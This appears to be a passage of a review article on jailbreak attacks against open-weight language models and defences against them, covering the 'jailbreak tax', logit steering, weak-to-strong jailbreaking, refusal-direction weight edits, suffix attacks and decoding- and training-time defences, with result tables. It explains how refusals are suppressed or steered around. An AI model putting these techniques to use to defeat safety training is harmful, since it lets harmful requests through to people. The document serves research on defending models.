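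Nikolić and colleagues produced refusals in three ways, including a system prompt that banned the subject and fine-tuning on examples of refusals. With the system prompt, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school-level arithmetic problems in GSM8K, while the 8B version refused 69.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's refusal rate to 95.1%.

The third method relied on a model's existing safety training. It reworded arithmetic problems to mention dangerous objects, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Because the strange wording could itself have made the problems harder, the method also included versions with harmless but equally odd objects, such as unicorns, and kept only problems that the model solved in that form.

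"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight attacks using mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. Every attack got past the refusals on mathematics, but the tax, meaning the share of the original accuracy lost, varied widely, even between attacks with similar success rates. It reached 92% for PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, and was small for many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. The best attacks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, so the refusal training had evidently left the knowledge in place.

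Nikolić and colleagues ran GCG, one of the eight attacks, on the 8B and 70B Llama models. They link the largest taxes to attacks that substantially change the instructions. GCG only adds text after the question, so by that reasoning its tax should be smaller than PAIR's, although the irrelevant tokens could still distract the model.

### Mathematics under logit steering

Lu and colleagues applied the same method to logit steering. Their target was a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to refuse mathematics. The helper was the ordinary 8B model, and the small aligned model was an 8B version with the same kind of refusal training as the target. They used 300 questions from GSM8K and 300 from each of three difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

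The table shows the share of all questions answered correctly for each model or attack, counting refusals as wrong. The first GSM8K figure is calculated from the reported jailbreak taxes.

| | GSM8K | MATH level 1 | MATH level 3 | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted 70B model | about 89% | 70% | 52% | 22% |
| 8B helper alone | 85% | 61% | 37% | 10% |
| Hybrid rule | 88% | 79% | 55% | 19% |
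| Multiplicative rule | 86% | 73% | 56% | 26% |
| Additive rule | 58% | 57% | 38% | 11% |
| Weak-to-strong, opening tokens only | 81–86% | 69–72% | 46–51% | 11–15% |

The helper does almost as well on GSM8K as the unrestricted 70B model, so the benchmark is a poor measure of what the target contributes. With 300 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so the hybrid's 88% is not clearly better than the helper's 85%.

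The hardest MATH problems provide stronger evidence than the harmfulness ratings do that a steered target uses abilities the helper lacks. The hybrid scores 19% on these problems and the helper scores 10%, so the hybrid's gain is three quarters of the gap between the helper and the unrestricted model. This gain is not a result of turning up the steering strength, because the hybrid rule has none, and exaggerating a contrast would not produce correct answers anyway.

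The multiplicative rule solved 26% of these problems, more than the hybrid. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it may well be real. The additive rule did hardly better than the helper, partly because the model answered only 51% of the hardest problems under that rule. On harmful requests to gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, only the hybrid matched the helper's ASR. A rule that is better at overcoming firm refusals may therefore not be better at preserving accuracy.

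Lu and colleagues conclude that their method has no jailbreak tax, and several of the taxes they report on MATH are negative. They attribute the negative values to selection. Harder problems need longer solutions and more often end in a refusal or run into the length limit, so the problems that do get answered are easier than average. On the hardest level, the hybrid answered 80% of the problems and got 24% of those right, while the unrestricted model got 22% of all the problems right. The hybrid's tax is therefore −8%, although it solved fewer problems in total.

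Selection can't explain the results on the easiest level, because the hybrid solved 79% of all the problems there, counting unanswered ones as wrong, while the unrestricted model solved 70%. Undoing a refusal should not make a model better at mathematics than it was before it learned to refuse, and the weaker helper is unlikely to have caused the improvement. The unrestricted model may have lost marks for badly formatted answers or for solutions that exceeded the length limit. If so, its true accuracy is higher than measured, and the taxes on MATH are larger than they appear.

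Stronger steering also reduced accuracy on hard questions, with little effect on easy ones. Lu and colleagues tested three steering strengths for the version of weak-to-strong jailbreaking that steers only the opening tokens. At the highest strength, the jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, was 1% on GSM8K and 32% on the hardest MATH problems.

They also plot their GSM8K results beside Nikolić and colleagues' published figures for GCG and other attacks. The hybrid had a tax of zero and nearly matched fine-tuning the target. But the 8B helper alone, without steering, would have a tax of only about 4% on the same questions, so an attack can do well on this comparison while getting most of its answers from the helper. A comparison with GCG on the hardest MATH problems would be much more informative, because a suffix attack doesn't use a helper.

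Conditions in this experiment were also unusually favourable to steering. The two small models differed only in their training to refuse mathematics, which closely matched the change made to the target, and the helper was an ordinary, capable model. To undo real safety training, an attacker has to use a base model or a small model altered to stop refusing, and neither matches the target's training as closely. The tax on harmful requests could therefore be higher.

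### Other options for someone who holds the weights

Anyone who can steer an open-weight model's logits can usually change its weights as well. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-2-chat 13B. They fine-tuned one copy on 100 harmful examples and steered the original with a 7B model trained on the same examples. On AdvBench, the attack success rate was 93.7% with fine-tuning and 99.4% with steering, and a reward model rated the harmfulness of the responses at 3.73 and 3.85 respectively. The gap in harmfulness was larger on MaliciousInstruct, where steering scored 4.29 and fine-tuning 3.47. On Vicuna 13B, however, the fine-tuned model's AdvBench responses were slightly more harmful.

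Steering again used a strength above 1, which may explain its small advantage. At this size, it also takes more computation in the long run. Running two 7B models alongside a 13B target more than doubles the computation per token, while a fine-tuned model needs no more than the original. Steering makes more sense when the attacker has the resources to run the target but not to train it.

Removing the refusal direction weakens even that case. Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as removing the direction from the activations at every step. The edit requires no gradients and no examples of harmful answers, and the edited model needs no extra computation. The table gives the edit's ASR on 159 HarmBench requests, along with GCG's HarmBench results.

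| Model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |

With the default system prompt, GCG did better than the weight edit on all three Llama 2 models. But an attacker who has the weights can leave the prompt out, so the middle column is the relevant one for them. The Qwen models were much less sensitive to the prompt. Qwen's default prompt is minimal compared with Llama 2's, but Arditi and colleagues found that the wording alone did not seem to explain the difference. The two families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

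Leaving out the prompt also removes the lead that Ratnakar and Vats report for Contrastive Logit Steering on Llama 2. The lead on Qwen 7B is better supported, since steering had an attack success rate of 91% there and the weight edit scored below 80% with or without the prompt. The forced first word could account for some of that difference.

On Llama 2 70B, the weight edit's success rate of 62.9% is well below the 99.2% for weak-to-strong jailbreaking, but the higher figure was measured by phrase matching under easier conditions. No published comparison described here tests both attacks on the same requests with the same judge, so it is unclear whether logit steering gives someone who holds a large model's weights much advantage over a one-time edit.

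## Defences and their limits

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences by the stage at which they act, from the prompt to training. Against decoding-time attacks, who controls that stage matters more than which stage it is. A company that hosts a model controls everything between the user's prompt and the finished text, so it can screen prompts, check responses, withhold token probabilities and steer decoding towards refusal. Once the weights are public, other people run the model with their own software, and the only safeguards left are those from training, which can build safeguards into the weights or keep harmful knowledge out of them.

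### Filtering prompts and responses

GCG suffixes are often gibberish, so a language model predicts them poorly and their perplexity is high. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Another defence has a second model paraphrase the prompt, which usually stops the suffix from working. A third, self-examination, has the model classify its own response as harmful or harmless.

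*SafeDecoding* compared these defences on two models from 2023. The attacks included GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts by mutating and recombining them. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and Llama 2's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

| Defence | GCG, Vicuna 7B | GCG, Llama-2-chat 7B | AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | MT-Bench, Llama-2-chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
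| None | 100% | 32% | 88% | 6.38 |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 4% | 70% | 5.52 |
| Self-examination | 12% | 12% | 4% | 1.31 |
| SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 0% | 6.07 |

*Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, and on all of them the perplexity filter stopped GCG completely but had no effect on AutoDAN. Self-examination worked against both attacks, but it flagged so many of Llama 2's harmless responses that the model became nearly useless.

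These filters do little against logit steering, which leaves no trace in the prompt. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) adds that checking responses works only for closed models. An attacker who runs the model can leave out the check.

### Limiting token probabilities

A provider can make logit steering much harder by returning few log-probabilities or none. A short list probably isn't a complete safeguard, since five log-probabilities per step were enough for some harmless steering in the earlier GPT-3.5 experiments. It helps most when the model is nearly certain to refuse, because every token on the list may then begin a refusal.

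The provider can also decline to continue a response that the user has started. Otherwise, an attacker could estimate the hidden probabilities by sampling the next token at each position many times. This would be slow, because measuring a probability of 1% with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points takes 1,000 requests, so a 300-token response would take 300,000 requests. A provider could easily notice that much traffic.

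Restricting access to log-probabilities and prefilled responses inconveniences legitimate users. Developers use log-probabilities to measure how confident a model is, and they sometimes write the start of a response to control its format. A provider could keep these features for trusted customers, or return only a rough indication of confidence.

### Steering towards refusal

Safety-aware decoding uses the attackers' arithmetic with the sign reversed, adding an estimated safety reward to each token's score. SafeDecoding gets its estimate from an expert model, a copy of the target fine-tuned on the target's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. It works with probabilities instead of logits:

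$$p'(v) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{target}}(v) + \alpha\,[\,p_{\mathrm{expert}}(v) - p_{\mathrm{target}}(v)\,]$$

In an invented example, a suffix leads the target to give "Sorry" a probability of 10%, "Here" 85% and "The" 5%. The expert, given the same suffix, assigns them 90%, 5% and 5%. At α = 0.5 the combined probabilities are 50%, 45% and 5%, and at α = 1 they match the expert's. An α above 1 extrapolates beyond the expert, much as emulated disalignment extrapolates beyond the base model.

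The method considers only tokens that both models rank highly and steers only the first two tokens of the response, so it adds just 3–7% to the time per token. The ASR could be low partly because the tests counted an attack as successful when the response contained no refusal phrases, and the method promotes those phrases. But the improvement is real, because GPT-4's harmfulness rating for Vicuna under GCG also fell, from 4.70 to 1.12 on a scale of 1 to 5.

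A drawback of stopping after two tokens is that the model first refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses. The paper calls these instances rare, but they make up 12% of the responses.

Alignment-Enhanced Decoding needs no second model. At each step it runs the target twice, once with the user's prompt and once with only the response so far, and mixes the two sets of logits:

$$z' = z_{\mathrm{prompt}} + c\,(z_{\mathrm{alone}} - z_{\mathrm{prompt}})$$

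The second run's input doesn't include the suffix, so the suffix can't influence it directly. The weight $c$ lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it by counting how many tokens it takes to cover most of the probability. A jailbreak prompt often leaves both agreement and refusal plausible, which raises the count. When the count is much higher with the prompt than without it, $c$ approaches 1.

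On GCG prompts, the method reduced the ASR from 40.0% to 6.4% on Vicuna 7B, from 24.5% to 7.5% on Llama-2-chat 7B, and from 26.7% to 15.0% on Llama 3 8B. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most two percentage points on four of the five models. However, Liu and colleagues again counted refusal phrases, and GPT-4's harmfulness rating for Llama 2 hardly changed (2.12 to 2.06). The defence may have made Llama 2 refuse more often without making its responses less harmful.

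The method also depends on the attack leaving the model undecided. When AutoDAN attacked Gemma 1.1 7B, the token count was far above its normal range in about 1% of cases, and the attack success rate fell only from 78% to 66%. An attack that makes the model confident in a harmful answer could therefore avoid triggering the defence.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAligner*, built almost an exact mirror image of weak-to-strong jailbreaking. They trained one small model on safe responses to 628 harmful requests and another on harmful responses to the same requests. At each token, they add the difference between the safe model and the harmful one to the target's predictions:

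$$s(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\mathrm{target}}(v) + \alpha\,[\,p_{\mathrm{safe}}(v) - p_{\mathrm{harmful}}(v)\,]$$

The method then applies softmax to these scores, which the paper describes as probabilities. If they were probabilities, softmax would make the result almost uniform. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, even the best token could get a probability of only about 0.002%. The method probably works on logits, or always picks the token with the highest score.

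Huang and colleagues tested AutoDAN but not GCG. GPT-4 rated the safety of the responses from 1 to 5, and SafeAligner raised the average from 1.20 to 4.92 on Qwen1.5 7B and from 4.27 to 4.92 on Llama 3 8B. A defence that works on one model may do nothing for another. SafeDecoding, which had stopped AutoDAN on Vicuna, scored only 1.17 on Qwen, and a simple reminder in the system prompt scored a perfect 5.00 on Llama 3 but 1.23 on Qwen.

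SafeAligner could also protect a 7-billion-parameter target using a pair of 0.5-billion-parameter models, one safe and one harmful, which suggests that safety differences transfer between sizes in both directions. Stronger steering made responses safer but less helpful, especially for small targets. A provider using SafeAligner would have to keep the harmful model private, because an attacker could use it for weak-to-strong jailbreaking.

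In the most recent result, Ratnakar and Vats ran Contrastive Logit Steering with a negative α. At α = −1, the ASR fell from 68.8% to 9.4% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 34% to 6.0% on Gemma 3 12B. Mild steering towards refusal also improved coherence on Qwen2.5 7B, from 3.84 to 4.14 out of 5. These figures are for plain AdvBench requests without adversarial suffixes, and the high starting rates may partly reflect a forced agreeing word. They also cover only harmful requests, but steering towards a prompt that demands refusals could make a model refuse harmless ones too.

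### Why an attacker can leave the defence out

All these methods change how software uses the model's output. They do not change the weights, so someone who downloads the model gets the original logits and can decode them without the defence. A developer could publish its decoding software with the model, but users could edit or replace it.

Even on a hosted model, safety-aware decoding doesn't prevent steering if the provider returns the adjusted scores and lets users choose tokens. In the earlier example, the logits for "Sorry", "Here" and "The" were 5, 2 and 1, and their safety rewards were +2, −2 and −1. An attacker had to subtract more than 0.75 times the reward to put "Here" first. If the provider adds the reward once, the logits become 7, 0 and 0, and the attacker has to subtract more than 1.75 times the reward. The threshold rises by 1, the multiple of the reward that the provider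 added. To stop the attack, the provider has to restrict access to the scores.

When the weights are public, training is the only remaining defence. A developer could, for example, train a model to imitate its own steered responses, but the result would be another aligned model whose logits an attacker can change.

### Making harmful answers less likely

Gradient ascent does the opposite of ordinary fine-tuning. It raises the model's loss on harmful answers to make them less likely. Zhao and colleagues tried this against their own attack. They write in their introduction that the defence lowers the attack success rate by 20%, but in their results the rate for weak-to-strong jailbreaking drops by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

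The small effect is unsurprising. Suppose the training lowers the logit of an agreeing token by 1 relative to refusal, and the small models raise it by 3 for each unit of α. An attacker can then cancel the training by increasing α by 1/3. To resist this, training would have to make harmful answers so unlikely that the α needed to recover them ruined the text, or remove the knowledge the model needs to produce them.

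Another approach trains the model on refusals that follow harmful beginnings, so that it learns to refuse beyond the first few tokens. This worked well against prefilling, but it depends on the model still being able to refuse. Rachidy and colleagues repeated this training on Llama-2-chat 7B, then used an attack that forces an agreeing opening and lowers the logits of common refusal words throughout the response. The ASR was 59.4%, down from 92.6% for the original model, but the attack could still suppress a late refusal in much the same way as an early one.

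### Deflecting instead of refusing

Strategic Deflection gives the model something safe to say when it can't refuse. If an attacker asks how to steal from a museum and forces the answer to begin with agreement, the model describes how museums protect their collections. This answer needs no refusal words, so suppressing those words doesn't block it.

To build the training data, Rachidy and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o turn each one into a harmless question on the same topic. They then had another model answer both versions after each of 34 agreeing openings, which gave 3,400 pairs. In every pair, the harmless answer $y^+$ and the harmful answer $y^-$ begin with the same words, so the model can't learn to tell them apart by the opening. The training minimises

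$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^+|x) - \beta \log \pi(y^-|x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y^+|x)$$

Here $x$ is the harmful request, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The first term widens the gap between the two answers, and the second raises the probability of the harmless answer itself. β scales the gap, and λ weights the second term.

The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, with a language model judging whether each response was harmful.

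| Model | Plain request: before | Plain request: after | Attack: before | Attack: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.2% | 0.4% | 94.7% | 13.1% |

The models still refused most plain harmful requests, though the refusal rate for Llama 3.2 fell from 95.8% to 85.6%. Scores on four short general benchmarks changed little, but these mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't show whether a model had started to deflect legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

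The training method seems to matter a great deal. When Rachidy and colleagues used the same data with direct preference optimisation, a common method that compares the model with a fixed reference copy, the ASR on Llama 3.2 was still 72.6%. One likely reason is that this method can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely. The second term in the formula prevents the harmless answer from becoming less likely. But the two methods also differ in their use of a reference copy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second term.

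The attack in these tests changes logits using a fixed opening and a fixed list of words, rather than subtracting a safety reward estimated from other models. Deflection might resist weak-to-strong jailbreaking fairly well, because the correction from the small models fades after the opening, while deflection and a harmful answer differ in the later words. But a helper trained on harmful answers could also promote harmful words later in the response. An attacker with the model from both before and after deflection training could compute an implicit reward for deflection and subtract it. If the earlier version is public, the attacker can use that instead.

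### Training on the output of an attack

Preference training needs harmful responses as examples of what to avoid, and well-aligned models rarely write them. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, get these examples from an attack called Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection. The attack tracks the probability of refusal words as the model writes and, when it rises, inserts a phrase that steers the response back towards compliance. In training, the model's normal refusal is the preferred response and the attacked response is the one to avoid.

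Chae and colleagues trained two models on data made from 2,000 harmful prompts. The average harmful rate on four test sets fell from about 37% to 7.6% for Alpaca and from 35.4% to 16.9% for Mistral 7B. Accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

The quality of the attacked responses made a large difference. Training on output from emulated disalignment reduced Alpaca's harmful rate to about 11% but raised Mistral's rate on AdvBench from 47.7% to 55.6%. Chae and colleagues found that emulated disalignment often produced cut-off or ungrammatical text. Mistral may therefore have learned to avoid broken sentences instead of harmful content.

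These tests show that attacks can supply training data that would otherwise be hard to collect. The tests used plain harmful requests, so they didn't measure whether the trained models resist logit steering.

### Removing knowledge and resisting retraining

The jailbreak-tax experiments showed that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a developer may do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Filtering caused no measured loss of unrelated abilities, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. They could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

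This work concentrated on fine-tuning, but filtering would probably help against logit steering, because subtracting a safety reward changes which of its possible answers the model gives and can't add facts it never learned. An attacker could use a helper model that knows those facts, but the answers would then depend on the helper's knowledge, and the large target model would contribute little beyond general skill. Filtering has a narrower use than refusal training because it suits subjects where harm depends on specialised facts, whereas harassment or fraud requires little more than an ability to write.

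Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive changes to the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the model so that those attacks failed. They reported that the safeguards resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*) found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning setup could defeat such safeguards.

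Even a fully successful safeguard of this kind might not stop a decoding-time attack, because the attack never changes the weights. An attacker can still subtract the model's tendency to refuse from the logits if the safeguard preserves that tendency. A safeguard that makes harmful knowledge unusable should help, for the same reason that filtering does. Of the training defences described here, only gradient ascent has a published result against steering with a second model, and that result was weak.

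### Whether to release the weights

Zhou and colleagues conclude from emulated disalignment that developers should reconsider open access to language models, even aligned ones. Their argument has some force because a provider that hosts its model can respond to a new attack by restricting access to log-probabilities or retraining the model. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so any safeguard in those weights also has to withstand attacks invented after release.

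The main objection to restricting access is that logit steering adds little to what someone with the weights can already do. Fine-tuning or editing the weights already removes many refusals with little compute, and a base model often complies without any attack. A developer who accepted the risk from these simpler methods would have little reason to restrict access only because of logit steering.

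Withholding only the base model would also achieve little, since attackers can get a safety reward from other sources. Withholding the aligned model too would block logit steering, fine-tuning and weight edits, but it would prevent everything else that people do with open weights.

Withholding model weights would also hinder safety research. SafeDecoding, Alignment-Enhanced Decoding, SafeAligner and Strategic Deflection all came from researchers who could read a model's logits or retrain it. Rachidy and colleagues could test an earlier defence against a new attack because they had the model's weights and the original code. But much of this work used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it doesn't show that researchers need open access to the most capable models. Developers could also give selected researchers access to those models without publishing the weights.

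Whether to release a model's weights therefore depends mainly on what the model could do for someone who has removed its refusals. If its harmful answers add little to what people can already find or get from other open models, withholding the weights prevents useful research for a small gain in safety. If it could give substantial help with something like a biological weapon, the developer should assume that refusal training will fail, and should filter the knowledge out or keep the weights private.
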